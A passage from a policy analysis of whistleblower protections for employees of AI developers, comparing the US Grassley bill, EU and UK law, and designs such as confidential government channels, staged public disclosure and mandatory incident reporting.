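| Salary only, plus damages for the vested shares | $2.24 million | 62% |
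| Back pay includes the shares that would have vested that year, plus damages for the vested shares | $3.92 million | 108% |

On the narrowest reading, double back pay would cover the loss only if the share price had fallen by three-quarters since the grant. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably does let people recover vested equity, but they call the law on unvested equity thin and contested. In *Shah v. Skillz*, for example, a court held that stock options are not wages. Private companies' shares are also hard to value, which gives a court another reason to call the loss speculative.

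They propose adding a few words stating that back pay includes equity. Sayidali and colleagues want another sentence that would expressly list clawing back equity as a form of retaliation. Both changes seem easy to justify because they would not widen what anyone may disclose.

### Should offering a silence clause be illegal?

Under the bill, a confidentiality agreement could not defeat a whistleblower's claim, but a company could still ask staff to sign one that appears to forbid reporting. Gitau and colleagues would follow the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and ban any agreement that people could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports. GAO found that unenforceable clauses still deter people, which supports this proposal, though its evidence was thin.

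A company could comply easily by adding a sentence to each agreement stating that nothing in it prevents a report to the government or to a manager. The ban would not affect ordinary protection for trade secrets, and it would probably also allow a promise not to call the company reckless in a newspaper.

The proposed penalties need more care. Gitau and colleagues suggest fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue for each retaliation violation. If Congress applied the same scale to silence clauses and counted every agreement separately, a company that had used a bad template for 500 leavers could face a maximum fine of five times its annual revenue. Capping the total fine for each template would avoid that.

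Some of the other proposals address pressures that money cannot relieve. Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing the job can mean leaving the country. The proposals would treat withdrawing a visa petition in response to a report as retaliation, and would let the person stay and work while the complaint was pending. They would also presume retaliation if the company acted against the employee within 90 days of a report, and would make deliberate retaliation a crime.

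### Public disclosure as a last resort

The bill gives no protection for going to the press. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal to add it has no American precedent. It would protect public disclosure if:

- an earlier report had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time
- the person reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious
- the person reasonably believed that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or concealment

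Classified information would stay outside the protection.

The third condition is too loose. Almost anyone who reports on a powerful employer can reasonably fear retaliation, so the exception could apply in almost every case. The EU's version requires the risk to arise from the particular circumstances of the case. The proposal also does not limit how much a person may publish. A researcher who had waited for a reply from a regulator could release a whole test plan, prompts included, when one sentence would have exposed the failure. Adding the EU's condition that the disclosure be necessary to reveal the wrongdoing would answer much of Achiam's objection.

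LawAI suggests that if developers worry about trade secrets, the law could protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely. That would protect secrets better than the current bill, under which an employee could write to any of the 535 members of Congress, few of whom can securely store a description of a model's weaknesses.

### What employers say

LawAI observed in 2025 that whistleblower protection was less controversial than other AI rules, even among people in the industry who usually oppose regulation. No large developer appears to have published a detailed case against Grassley's bill.

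In comments filed in 2010 on the SEC's planned whistleblower programme, the US Chamber of Commerce raised employers' general objection that rewards for going to the government would draw people away from companies' own compliance systems. It argued that employees should therefore have to report internally first. The SEC refused to require this but made internal reporting count in favour of a larger award.

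The argument for telling a supervisor first has some force for AI, because a manager who hears about a skipped test can have somebody run it the same day, while an agency might take weeks to open a file. The argument has no force if that manager cancelled the test. New York's compromise, under which employees tell a supervisor first, with exceptions, would suit both situations.

Grassley answers business by arguing that the bill is compatible with free enterprise because the government is "legitimately a referee" (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*). This argument justifies reports to the government, but not necessarily to the press.

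### Reform in the UK

British law already protects reports of danger and some public disclosures, so reformers there focus on who receives reports. The smallest change would be to make the AI Security Institute a prescribed person, which ministers could do without a new Act, though there is no sign that they have. To avoid discouraging companies from cooperating with the institute, ministers could instead name a separate unit that passes technical questions to it.

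A more ambitious idea is an Office of the Whistleblower, a single body for every industry. Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed one in a 2022 bill that would also have replaced the existing whistleblowing law. The bill did not pass. An office could set standards for handling reports and act against employers who retaliate. Researchers would not have to work out whether Camden Council is the right body to tell about a dangerous model, but the office would need to hire or borrow people who understand models. The government is still consulting on the whistleblowing framework, and ministers have not committed to either change.

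### Three designs compared

Most of these proposals combine three designs. The first is a confidential channel to a government office, as LawAI recommends. The second is a staged right to go public, as in the EU. The third requires companies to report to the government themselves, so the public depends less on insiders. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would also require them to hire licensed auditors to check that they follow their safety frameworks.

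| | Confidential channel | Staged right to go public | Mandatory company reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for technical secrets | Strong, if the office is secure | Weak, unless the law limits what people may publish | Strong; public versions can leave them out |
| A skipped test | The office can demand the records | The public learns of it if officials do nothing | An auditor may find it, but it is not an incident |
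| A lawful danger | Covered, if the law does not require a violation | Covered on the same condition | Covered only if the company must assess and report that risk |
| Likeliest failure | The office ignores the report | Someone publishes too early or too much | The company conceals the problem |

Mandatory reporting helps most with ordinary incidents, because the government learns of them without anyone having to risk a career. It works badly when a company is dishonest, and the auditors in the draft would depend on the developers that hire them, although the government could revoke their licences for a lack of independence. Insiders would still have to expose concealment, but their position would be stronger, because failing to report is itself illegal and an official can easily check whether a report was filed.

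The confidential channel is the best place for an insider to start. It protects technical secrets, and a mistaken report does limited damage. But a small or reluctant agency can leave a report unread while the law still forbids the insider to tell anyone else. Governments also buy AI from the companies they oversee, which gives them their own reasons to avoid a scandal.

A staged right to go public addresses that weakness but reduces security. The reduction would be fairly small if the right began only after a fixed period without action, say three months, and covered only the governance failure. The researcher could then tell a newspaper that the company had skipped the test and that the agency had known since September, but could not hand over the test.
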